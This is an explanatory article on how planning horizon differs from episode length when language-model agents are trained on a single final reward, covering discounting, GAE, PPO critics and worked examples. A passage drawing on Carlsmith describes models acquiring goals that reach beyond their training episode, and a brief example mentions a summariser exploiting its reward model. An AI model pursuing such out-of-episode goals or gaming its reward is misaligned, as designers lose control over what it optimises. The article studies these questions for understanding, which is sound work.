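# Effective planning horizon and episode length in reinforcement learning from final outcomes

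## What is the difference between episode length and planning horizon?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. Episode length is how long a single attempt at a task lasts, while the planning horizon is how far into the future the system looks when it decides what to do.

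The difference between episode length and planning horizon became a practical concern when developers began to train language models on long jobs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes two waves of reinforcement learning for language models. In the first, a model wrote one answer to a mathematics or coding problem and was scored on whether it was right. In the second, which began in 2024, the model browses the web, runs code and uses other software over 10 to 100 or more rounds, and usually still gets its score only at the end. Training on jobs that last days or weeks extends the same method. This method doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on two-week jobs will learn to plan two weeks ahead. The agent may plan much less far ahead than that, or further.

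### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The system that acts is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, and a coding agent's is the files, the terminal and the output of the programs it runs. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into a choice of action, usually as a set of probabilities. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

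An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to the reset, such as one game of chess. After the reset, the agent starts over, keeping only the changes that training has made to its policy.

During an episode the agent collects rewards, which are plain numbers. Training aims at the return, the total of all rewards from the present moment to the end, with later rewards possibly counting for less. In the notation of Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the return from step t of an episode that ends at step T is

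$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1} R_k$$

The sign Σ means adding up one term for every step k from t + 1 to T. R_k is the reward at step k, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% as much, while at γ = 1 delay does not reduce its weight.

A terminal reward is a single score at the end of the episode, so every term in the sum except the last is zero. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. With γ at 1, the return at every token equals the final score.

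A critic is a learned model that predicts the final reward from the present situation, as a chess commentator might put White's chances at 60% mid-game. The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to turn out than the policy's average action in the same situation. If the average move wins 60% of the time and a particular move wins 66%, that move's advantage is 0.06. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody knows the true advantages of a real agent's actions, so every training method has to estimate them. Credit assignment is the underlying problem of working out which decisions in an episode caused its reward.

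### A research agent with one verdict

Suppose an agent spends 14 days on a machine-learning research question, such as whether a published method still works on a larger dataset. It takes 2,000 turns, and in each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, and its environment returns the result. It writes 2 million tokens in total, an average of 1,000 per turn. On the last day it submits its code and findings, and an automatic check compares them with an answer the developers already have. The agent receives no score until this check, which gives it a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail.

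The research agent is invented, but its episodes have a standard structure. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, defines an episode as a series of turns, each with reasoning, an action and an observation, followed by a final answer that earns a 0 or a 1. In a software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The research agent takes about thirty times as many turns.

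Suppose the agent passes one attempt in four. The simplest methods subtract that average from each attempt's result and use the difference as the estimated advantage of everything the agent did, which is 0.75 for a pass and -0.25 for a fail. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, works similarly, and in the setup of *Self-Credit* it applies one advantage to every token the model wrote. After a pass, training raises the probability of all 2 million tokens, including the ones that launched a useless three-day experiment, and after a fail it lowers the probability of them all. Zhang points out that a wrong command at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. According to *TRACE* (2026), the final outcome does not identify which turns made success more or less likely.

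### Three horizons

"Planning horizon" can refer to three distances. The objective horizon is how far ahead consequences count towards the quantity that training is set up to maximise. Designers fix it when they choose the reward and the discount factor. The credit horizon is the greatest distance between a decision and its reward at which training can still distinguish good decisions from bad ones with the available data. More data lengthens it and noise shortens it. The effective planning horizon is how far ahead consequences influence the trained agent's behaviour. It is a property of the trained agent and cannot be determined from the training setup.

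For example, an agent might run a greenhouse for 30 days, with the weight of the tomatoes on day 30 as its only reward. Without discounting, the objective horizon is 30 days, because a plant that dies on day 1 lowers the final weight just as one that dies on day 29 does. If the weather changes the harvest by several kilos from one attempt to the next, and the choice of soil on day 1 changes it by 100 grams, then 200 attempts are enough to reveal that picking on day 25 is a mistake, since it lowers the harvest by kilos, but not enough to detect the effect of the soil. If no choice before day 20 has a detectable effect, the credit horizon is ten days. The resulting agent's effective planning horizon may be even shorter. If it has learned to water dry plants and pick red tomatoes, that horizon is about one day, because its choices depend on how the plants look today and what will happen to them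 by tomorrow.

The effective planning horizon can also be longer than the credit horizon. A language model that has read gardening books may choose the soil for the sake of the harvest on its first attempt, although the reinforcement learning data could never have taught it to. In that case, its effective planning horizon is 30 days, while the credit horizon is still ten. If the designers then reward only the growth over the next five days, the objective horizon drops to five days, but the model may still plan for the harvest.

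Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* makes a similar distinction. An "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit with a reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. An "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising. These correspond closely to nominal episode length and objective horizon, and Carlsmith warns that only a close look at the training process can establish whether they coincide. A model can also end up pursuing goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. For example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes could learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time, since pursuing that goal may also work quite well within the ten minutes. Carlsmith argues that this is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

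A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If it runs for six weeks and is scored on the room's comfort at the end, it will do well. The episode and the objective horizon are both six weeks long, but the thermostat's planning horizon is at most one step. A good result on a long task is therefore weak evidence of foresight, because many long tasks can be done well through a series of sensible short-sighted choices.

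Something like this happened in a two-week project described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini set 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini appointed no agent to manage high-level goals, and in most cases each agent took up the "next most obvious" problem. That approach suits a compiler, because test suites show what is still broken. Working this way may have caused trouble late in the project, when new features frequently broke old ones, though an agent can break old code for reasons other than a short planning horizon. Carlini was using a finished model, not training one, and the project does not show how far ahead the model could have planned if the job had required it.

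Foresight also differs from good habits. An agent that backs up its files every evening benefits when a disk fails a week later, but it may make the backups only because training reinforced the habit. We can test this by telling the agent that the job ends tonight and nobody will need the files. An agent that is planning for next week will then skip the backup, while one acting from habit will probably still make it.

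### How far a decision lies from its reward

In some long tasks, the reward that shows whether a decision was good comes soon after the decision. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a measure of this delay, the credit assignment length. In a given situation, it is the smallest n for which a best action has a strictly higher total expected reward over the next n steps than every inferior action. For a policy, it is the largest such n over all the situations the policy encounters, and for a task, it is the smallest value that any optimal policy achieves.

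On this measure, a 1,500-step maze that Ni and colleagues designed has a length of 1, because the next reward is already higher for the right move. They give a length of at most 225 for a 4,000-step benchmark maze. Both tasks still require long memory. In the 1,500-step maze, the agent needs to remember an observation from the start of the episode until the end, even though it doesn't have to look far ahead.

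With a terminal reward, the credit assignment length is the whole episode, because the reward doesn't reflect the benefit of a good first action until the final step. For the research agent, that is 2,000 turns. The length depends on when the score arrives, not on how long the consequences take to unfold. A badly chosen dataset on day 1 may have doomed the project by day 2, but the reward won't reflect this until day 14. An earlier check would shorten the length without changing the research. The credit horizon is how much of the credit assignment length training can cover with its data, and it may be far shorter than the task requires.

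### Days, turns, tokens and decisions

A model that writes 50 tokens a second would need about 11 hours to produce 2 million tokens, roughly 3% of the 336 hours in fourteen days. It would spend the rest waiting for experiments to finish. If the experiments ran ten times faster, the job would take less than two days, with the same 2,000 turns and the same choices to make. Some of the waiting may not be useful, since Carlini found that Claude, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

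Clock time is a poor guide to the amount of work as well. Carlini's agents wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, more than forty times as many. Both totals cover more than a single agent's attempt. Carlini's compiler project consisted of nearly 2,000 sessions, averaging about 70,000 output tokens each, and every session began with no context except what earlier ones had left in the files. In training, whether that counts as one two-week episode or 2,000 short ones would depend on where the designers put the reset and the reward.

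An episode's length in tokens depends on whether the count includes what the agent reads or only what it writes. The compiler agents read 2 billion tokens, fourteen times as many as they wrote. Training adjusts only the tokens the agent writes, since tool outputs come from the environment, as *TRACE* notes. The research agent's 2 million tokens are those it writes.

According to Zhang, work on single answers usually treats each token as an action, whereas work on agents treats the model's complete response in a turn as one action. The research agent therefore makes 2 million decisions if we count tokens, or 2,000 if we count turns. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes how the score is given for the whole episode but the update is applied token by token, so a training method must decide how much credit to give each action and then how to divide it among the action's tokens.

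The choice of unit also changes what the discount factor means. OpenAI (2018) trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. An average game lasts 45 minutes, or about 80,000 ticks of the game's clock. The system acts on every fourth tick, so it makes about 20,000 moves per game. With γ at 0.9997 per move, a reward lost half its weight for every five minutes of delay. If the research agent used the same γ per token, a reward would lose half its weight over about 2,300 tokens, little more than two turns. If it used that γ per turn, the halving would take about 2,300 turns, which is longer than the entire job, and the objective horizon would be a thousand times longer than with the per-token discount.

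Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) avoided the ambiguity in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* by stating the horizon in game time. Agents from this project beat the world champions, though the longest horizon the team tested was 6 to 12 minutes of a 45-minute game. The agents also received rewards during play, for example for gathering resources, so their task was easier than that of an agent rewarded only at the end.

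Important decisions are the most meaningful unit, but they are the hardest to count because identifying them takes judgement, whereas software logs turns and tokens automatically. Most actions in Dota 2, such as ordering a character to walk somewhere, matter little by themselves, while a few can alter the strategic course of the game. In chess, OpenAI observes, almost every move is strategic. Most of the research agent's 2,000 turns are minor, such as listing files, fixing typing errors or checking whether a job has finished. Perhaps twenty decide the outcome, such as choosing the dataset or deciding when to abandon a failing approach. Two such choices might be ten days, 1,500 turns or 1.5 million tokens apart, with only five other important decisions between them.

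Designers also don't fully control the length of an episode. A language model ends its own output, so Yang and colleagues describe the length as emerging from the policy. If a research agent submits its findings on day 3 of a 14-day task, the episode lasts three days.

### Two other meanings of "effective horizon"

The technical literature uses similar phrases for different quantities. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022), following earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, defines the "effective planning horizon" as 1/(1 − γ) steps, a setting of the learner that depends on the discount factor γ it plans with. A learner with little data may do better with a shorter horizon than the task itself sets. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" to describe the difficulty of a task. It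 is roughly the number of steps of exhaustive look-ahead needed to find the best next action if random play evaluates everything after them. Neither quantity measures how far ahead a trained agent looks.

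## What does one reward at the end ask an agent to optimise?

When the only reward is undiscounted and comes at the end of an episode, an early decision counts as much as a late one with the same effect on the expected reward. If a choice on day 1 raises the research agent's chance of passing by 15 percentage points, it gets the same weight in the average training update as a choice on day 14 with the same effect. This follows from the policy gradient, the formula behind GRPO and most other reinforcement learning methods for language models.

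### The policy gradient, term by term

Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, written as θ (theta). The aim is to increase J(θ), the average final reward over all the episodes the agent could produce. When the reward is 0 or 1, J is the pass rate. The gradient, ∇J, gives the rate at which J changes as each parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction of the gradient.

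The probability of a complete episode is a long product. At turn t the agent is in a situation s_t, meaning everything it has read and written so far, and it takes an action a_t with probability π(a_t | s_t). The environment then responds with some probability of its own. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. With R for the final reward and T for the number of turns, this leaves

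$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

E is an average over episodes. Each ∇ log π term is a direction, and moving the parameters that way makes the action from turn t more likely in that situation. R multiplies all T directions equally, so good and bad decisions within a single episode get the same weight.

The distinction appears in the average. In any situation the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, and the ∇ log π directions cancel out when we weight them by how often the policy takes each action. We can therefore subtract from R any number that doesn't depend on the action at turn t, and the average update stays the same. A convenient choice is V(s_t), the average final reward from that situation onwards. Among the episodes in which the agent takes action a_t there, R has its own average,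 Q(s_t, a_t). Zhang defines the advantage A as Q minus V, and substituting it gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

With γ at 1, nothing in this expression depends on how many turns are left.

The choice of what counts as an action also makes no difference here, although it greatly changes what a discount factor means. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) compares a language model update that treats the whole answer as a single action with one that treats each token as an action. With one score at the end, the return from every token onwards equals that score, R, so the two formulas are identical.

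The whole-answer and token-by-token versions differ once rewards arrive along the way. The whole-answer version then adds noise, because it multiplies each token's direction by earlier rewards that the token cannot have influenced. Jang said on the podcast, though, that the token-by-token version was noisier. According to Jang, laboratories score whole answers because they have no good way to score single tokens. For instance, code passes or fails its tests as a finished program.

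### A choice of dataset

Suppose the research agent has to choose between two datasets at turn 1, and it picks the good one half the time. With the good dataset it goes on to pass 60% of its attempts, and with the bad one 30%. Its overall pass rate is 45%, which serves as the baseline. Every action in a passing attempt then gets a weight of 1 − 0.45 = +0.55, and every action in a failing attempt gets 0 − 0.45 = −0.45. In 100 typical attempts, the choice of dataset collects these weights:

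| Dataset | Attempts | Passes, at +0.55 | Fails, at −0.45 | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 50 | 30 | 20 | +7.5 | +0.15 |
| Bad | 50 | 15 | 35 | −7.5 | −0.15 |

The averages equal the two advantages, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 and 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. The training method gave the same weight to all 2,000 turns of each attempt, without identifying the dataset as important. The difference emerged because good datasets were more common among the attempts that passed.

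The table would be the same if the choice came at turn 1,999, perhaps when the agent has to decide which of two sets of results to submit, with the same 60% and 30% chances. However, if running the useless three-day experiment makes no difference to the chance of passing, its advantage is zero, and the increases after passes cancel the decreases after fails.

The advantage of an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. An agent that can't yet train a model properly might pass 5% of its attempts with either dataset. Its choice of dataset then has an advantage of zero, so training won't favour the good one until the agent gets better at the later steps. Zhang makes the general point that credit for an action has no fixed value, because a different continuation, horizon or verifier (the check that produces the score) defines a different quantity. The advantage also depends on how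 often the agent already makes the choice. Once the agent picks the good dataset 90% of the time, its pass rate is 57%, so the good choice has an advantage of only 0.03 and the bad one −0.27.

So a terminal reward favours the first move that leads to the best result given how this agent, at this stage of training, will handle the other 1,999 turns. That move may differ from the first move of the best plan anyone could make on day 1.

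### Is there a horizon to choose?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a language model to write summaries that people would prefer. A second model, trained on people's comparisons of summaries, gave each complete summary a single score. In an online discussion of the paper, two readers disagreed at first about whether such a setup has a horizon.

One reader proposed that people instead mark individual bad words, such as "Canada" in "Paris, the capital of Canada", and said that the paper's method, by contrast, had no horizon as such. The other reader objected that both schemes have a horizon, using the term to mean the number of steps over which training has to assign credit. By that definition, the horizon is the length of the text in the paper's method and 1 in the proposal.

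The first reader replied that the formulas can include such a setting, but with only a final reward there is no reason to make it shorter than the episode. Shortening it by n steps sets the predicted value to zero for the first n steps. With a horizon of 1 and no other change, the trained model would match the original at every token except the last, and training would attribute the whole score to that last token. A horizon of 1 makes sense only with intermediate rewards. The second reader agreed. Both held that the timing of the rewards determines the horizon, so choosing a single final reward means choosing a horizon as long as the episode. For example, a research agent trained with a horizon of one turn would learn something about how to submit its findings but nothing about datasets.

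Noise can give designers a practical reason to use a shorter horizon, but the agent then optimises something other than the final score.

In practice, the final score is also not quite the whole objective. Jang mentions that language model training includes some per-token terms, such as a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. In samples that Stiennon and colleagues produced without such a penalty, summaries ended in a rude plea for help, apparently because the model that supplied the final reward scored that ending highly.

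### Where the episode ends

Carlsmith's distinction between the intuitive and the incentivized episode matters when an episode has no clear end. The intuitive episode is whatever the designers call an episode. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which its consequences can still change the gradients that training applies. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. It may be much shorter.

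Carlsmith gives an example in which the two could differ. Each day an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. Always giving would earn 10 a day, compared with 1 for always taking. But a policy gradient that uses only the day's own reward credits today's choice with 1 for taking and 0 for giving, because the gift counts towards the next day's return. In experiments that Carlsmith describes, Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that simple policy-gradient agents learn to take. The day is therefore the incentivized episode here, even though the agent's choices affect its later rewards.

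Treating each day as a separate episode and ignoring later rewards is not always enough to confine an agent's incentive to one day. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, and set it to ignore rewards from later days. With some settings, the agents still cooperated almost 90% of the time. This is probably because, when an agent gives several days in a row, each gift coincides with the arrival of the previous day's gift. The agent's estimate for giving then rises, even though the reward came from the previous day's choice.

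An extra layer of selection can have a similar effect. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft and learn as they go. The designers then keep only the agent that does best in the final game. This puts some pressure on agents to sacrifice early games to do better in the last one, although Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to exert much weaker pressure than direct gradient updates in some cases.

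In long software projects such as Carlini's compiler, files pass from one session to the next. If developers trained an agent on such sessions and scored each one separately, writing clear notes would take effort in the current session but raise only the next session's score. A single score for the whole project would give writing the notes a positive advantage if the notes made success more likely.

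### What cuts the objective horizon without discounting

Even at γ = 1, the objective horizon can be much shorter than the work the designers have in mind. The simplest cause is scoring the work before its consequences appear. If the research agent is scored on day 14 and its code corrupts a shared database in week 5, the score is already final, so the careless code gets the same advantage as careful code that produces the same findings. Running the agent for longer doesn't extend the objective horizon unless the scoring also happens later.

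Designers can try to get round this by having a judge predict an action's long-term results and rewarding the agent on that prediction. Carlsmith's example is a company that wants a model to care about long-term profit, so it gives short-term rewards for actions that seem likely to raise that profit. If the judges are good enough, the policy with the highest reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. But the gradients depend on the judges' forecast, not on the profit itself, so an action that looks prudent still gets full reward even if it turns out badly years later. Carlsmith therefore still counts long-term profit as a goal beyond the episode.

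A verifier that checks only the final state leaves out a different set of consequences, those that occur along the way and don't affect the final state. Suppose the research agent occupies a shared computing cluster from day 3 to day 9, delays everyone else's work, and then releases it. If the verifier checks only the submitted findings, the delay doesn't affect the reward. Similarly, if the only reward in a greenhouse is the weight of tomatoes on day 30, it doesn't count that the plants fall ill on day 5 and recover fully by day 12. The agent still has to plan ahead, because an early choice gets its full advantage if its effects last until the end.

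A comment under Carlsmith's essay proposes treating the episode as roughly the region of time and space that contains everything on a causal path from an action to the reward. The delay to the other users is on no such path, even though it happens in the middle of the fourteen days.

A hard cap on length can reverse the sign of an update. Suppose work with the good dataset always takes 2,200 turns and work with the bad one always takes 1,500. Finished work passes at the same rates as before, 60% and 30%. The developers stop every attempt at 2,000 turns and score unfinished work as a fail. Attempts with the good dataset now never pass, while those with the bad one still pass 30% of the time. If the agent chooses each dataset half the time, the baseline is 15%, and the advantages are −0.15 for the good dataset and +0.15 for the bad one. Training therefore teaches the agent to choose the bad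 dataset, which is the better choice under the cap. Raising the cap to 2,500 turns would restore the original signs. An agent trained under the lower cap might look short-sighted in a job without a cap, even though it learned what its reward specified.

### Right on average

These results all describe the average update, but training uses only a sample of episodes. In the original dataset example, 20 of the 100 attempts use the good dataset and fail, and 15 use the bad dataset and pass. In those 35 attempts, the update pushes the choice of dataset in the wrong direction. If the two datasets led to pass rates of 46% and 44% instead, 49 attempts in 100 would push the wrong way. The policy gradient has the correct sign in both cases, at turn 1 and at turn 1,999, but the formula does not give the number of episodes needed to distinguish that sign from noise.

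## How do discounting and advantage estimation shorten the horizon?

Averaging over more episodes reduces noise, but two-week episodes are slow to collect, so designers also reduce noise with two settings, each a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ (gamma) lowers the weight of late rewards, and λ (lambda) lowers the weight of later events when training estimates an action's advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, has both settings. Lowering γ shortens the objective horizon because it changes what training maximises. Lowering λ doesn't change the objective, but it can shorten the credit horizon, depending on how good the critic is.

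### What a discount factor does to a distant reward

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted return of

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, the same as 100 steps at full weight, so researchers speak of a 100-step horizon. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value, so the horizon is not a cut-off. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half, is ln 0.5 / ln γ, or roughly 0.69/(1 − γ).

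| γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | Weight of a reward 2,000 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.000000002 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.14 |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 steps | 2,310 steps | 0.55 |
| 1 | unlimited | none | 1 |

With γ at 0.99 per turn, a pass on the last of the research agent's 2,000 turns is worth about two billionths of a point at turn 1. If every attempt takes the same number of turns, the discount shrinks the value of both datasets by the same factor, so the good one still has the higher value. But its advantage falls from 0.15 to less than a billionth, so the last few hundred turns dominate the updates to the model's parameters. Any other term in the objective, such as a penalty for drifting from a reference model, will also outweigh the signal from day 1.

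Part of this imbalance arises because implementations usually leave out a factor in the exact gradient of the discounted objective, γ to the power t, as Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*. This factor shrinks the updates for late turns. With a single reward at the end, the factor and the discount on the reward multiply to the same number at every turn, so including it would give early and late decisions equal weight.

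If attempts differ in length, a discount can change which action is best. The good dataset doubles the chance of passing, from 30% to 60%, but at γ = 0.99 discounting halves the value of a reward every 69 turns or so. The good dataset is therefore the better choice only if it adds fewer than about 69 turns. If it adds 100, its discounted value is 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the bad dataset, and training favours the bad one.

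Rewards along the way can have the same effect. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) compare two routes. One gives a reward of 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, while the other gives nothing now and 2 at the next step. An agent with γ below 1/3 will take the first route and receive half the total reward. Every task of fixed length has a critical value of γ above which the best discounted policy also earns the highest undiscounted total. In practice, that value is hard to find and hard to train with.

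### Generalized advantage estimation, step by step

PPO usually estimates advantages with a method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For a language model with one reward at the end and γ at 1, it works as follows. The critic predicts the final reward at every token, which gives a series of predictions V. For each token, GAE computes the temporal-difference error, written δ (delta):

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

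Before the last token r is zero, so δ is simply the change in the critic's prediction when the model adds that token. At the last token it is the actual score minus the last prediction, R − V. GAE then adds up the errors from the present token onwards, multiplying by λ once for each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, so the advantage estimate is R − V(s_t), the actual result minus the critic's prediction at that point. At λ = 0 the estimate includes only the next change in the prediction.

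The final score appears only in the last δ, so its weight in the advantage estimate for a token k steps earlier is λ^k. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, this weight halves about every 14 tokens, falling to 0.6% at 100 tokens and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. In practice, the score directly affects only the last sentence or two.

An accurate critic can make up for this. Suppose GAE treats each of the research agent's turns as one action, and an exact critic predicts 0.45 before the choice of dataset and 0.60 once the agent has picked the good one. The δ for that choice is +0.15, which is its true advantage, and the estimate is right on average for any λ. If the critic instead keeps predicting 0.45 until the verdict arrives, every δ is zero except the last, which is +0.55 after a pass. The choice of dataset then receives 0.55 × 0.95¹⁹⁹⁹, which is effectively zero, and only decisions in the last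 hundred turns get appreciable credit.

With λ below 1, the credit horizon depends on how early in an episode the critic can distinguish promising situations from hopeless ones. The critic learns this from the same late reward, and in a standard setup its training targets also come from GAE with the same λ. Repeated updates can carry the signal further back, but they also carry errors in the critic's later predictions into its earlier ones.

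### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

PPO had already worked well for games, robots and short answers when developers tried it on models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, scoring each final answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. With default settings, the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its results got worse.

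Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to two faults in the critic. The first arises because developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model trained to score finished answers. Such a model gives lower scores to unfinished text, so its predictions rise as an answer goes on, even when the reasoning is poor. Under GAE, each rise counts as a sign of a good token. They found that earlier tokens received larger false advantages than later ones, which pushed the model towards short answers.

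The other fault is that the reward decays at λ = 0.95. They explain that this default comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and the total is very noisy. A single score for a mathematics answer doesn't build up noise like this, so a critic can learn from it directly.

To fix this, they first train the critic on answers from a fixed copy of the model, and start to change the policy only once the critic's predictions are reasonable. They also set λ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final score reaches every token undiminished, and to 0.95 for the policy's advantages. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% at the first attempt and the repaired version solved 41.9%. GRPO, which has no critic, solved 35.8%. When the length limit was doubled,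 the repaired version reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

The scores don't clearly separate the two faults. A run without separate values of λ and a run with λ at 1 for both the critic and the policy each scored 29.4%. The two runs also match on several other measures, so they may well be the same setup. If so, the 12-point drop comes from extra noise in the policy's updates rather than from decay in the critic's targets.

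The comparison of λ values for the policy is more informative. With the critic's λ at 1, Yuan and colleagues measured 34.3% at a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. At 0.95, the final score contributes almost nothing directly to the advantage of a token written thousands of tokens before the end. That advantage comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. The higher result at 0.95 than at 1, where the policy learns from the final score itself, is good evidence that a well-prepared critic can substitute for a distant reward, at least on problems of this length.

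### How good are the critics?

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured critics more directly, with less encouraging results. They stopped a model's answers at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model complete the answer from each point up to 128 times. The share of correct completions is a good estimate of the true value at that point. They then checked whether the critic's prediction and this estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. For a standard PPO critic, the two agreed 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

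In one answer, the model followed a correct step in a trigonometry problem with the false claim that "the only solution is x=0". The chance of a correct ending fell by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by 4.

This measure weights small and large changes equally, so a critic could score poorly on it and still detect the decisive moments. But in a separate test of standard critics, excluding changes smaller than their margin of error raised the agreement only to about 51%.

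These runs had γ and λ at 1, so reward decay was not the cause. At λ = 1 the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, and a bad baseline makes updates noisier without changing their average direction. With a lower λ, the same errors would also bias the average update.

Wang and colleagues' critic produces an adjustment for each token and adds these up on a log-odds scale into a running prediction, though it still trains only on final outcomes. Average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The new critic also outperformed the standard one with the policy's λ at 0.95 and at 0. But when both critics trained on the same fixed policy, the new one got the direction right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the standard one, so even the new critic would be a weak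 substitute for the final score over a long distance.

These answers were about 8,000 tokens long. In a 2-million-token project, a critic would need to predict from the first day's work the result of an automatic check on day 14.

### Near the end of an episode

GAE was designed for episodes without an end, and finite episodes distort it. It is a weighted average of estimates, each of which follows the real episode for some number of steps and then relies on the critic for the rest. The one-step estimate gets a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step estimate gets (1 − λ)λ, and so on. Estimates that would run past the end of the episode don't exist, and the standard formula gives all their weight to the longest one available. Döring and colleagues call this "tail-mass collapse".

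Only the longest estimate contains the final reward. At λ = 0.95, that estimate gets 63% of the weight with ten steps left, but 0.6% with 100 steps left. So a single run of PPO relies on the actual outcome for the last few decisions and on the critic for earlier ones.

Döring and colleagues spread the leftover weight proportionally over all the available estimates. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing in which the last moments matter most, the agent learned substantially faster across 20 runs and landed sooner. They think the likely reason is lower noise just before the landing. But ten steps before the end, the correction cuts the direct weight of the final reward from 63% to about 8%. It therefore relies on the critic even more than the standard formula does, and it does not lengthen the horizon.

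### Why designers shorten the horizon on purpose

An agent that plans over a shorter horizon can perform better even when it is judged over the longer one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) for agents that estimate from data where each action leads and then plan with those estimates. A shorter horizon can help these agents because errors in the estimates accumulate along a planned path, and a long plan may pursue opportunities that do not exist. If an agent knew the environment exactly, planning less far ahead could only lower its performance.

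Their theorem limits how much the agent loses when the task sets a discount factor γ and the agent plans with a lower one, γ_p. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma - \gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)} R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_p)^2} \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n} \ln \frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

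R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and δ, unrelated to the δ in GAE, is the accepted probability that the limit fails. |Π| is the number of policies that are best in at least one environment with these rewards. It is 1 when γ_p is 0, since only the immediate reward counts, and it grows with γ_p.

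The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which vanishes when γ_p equals γ. The second is the loss from inaccurate estimates, which shrinks with more data and grows steeply with γ_p. Lowering γ_p from 0.99 to 0.9 divides the factor in front of the square root by 100. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take 10,000 times as many samples.

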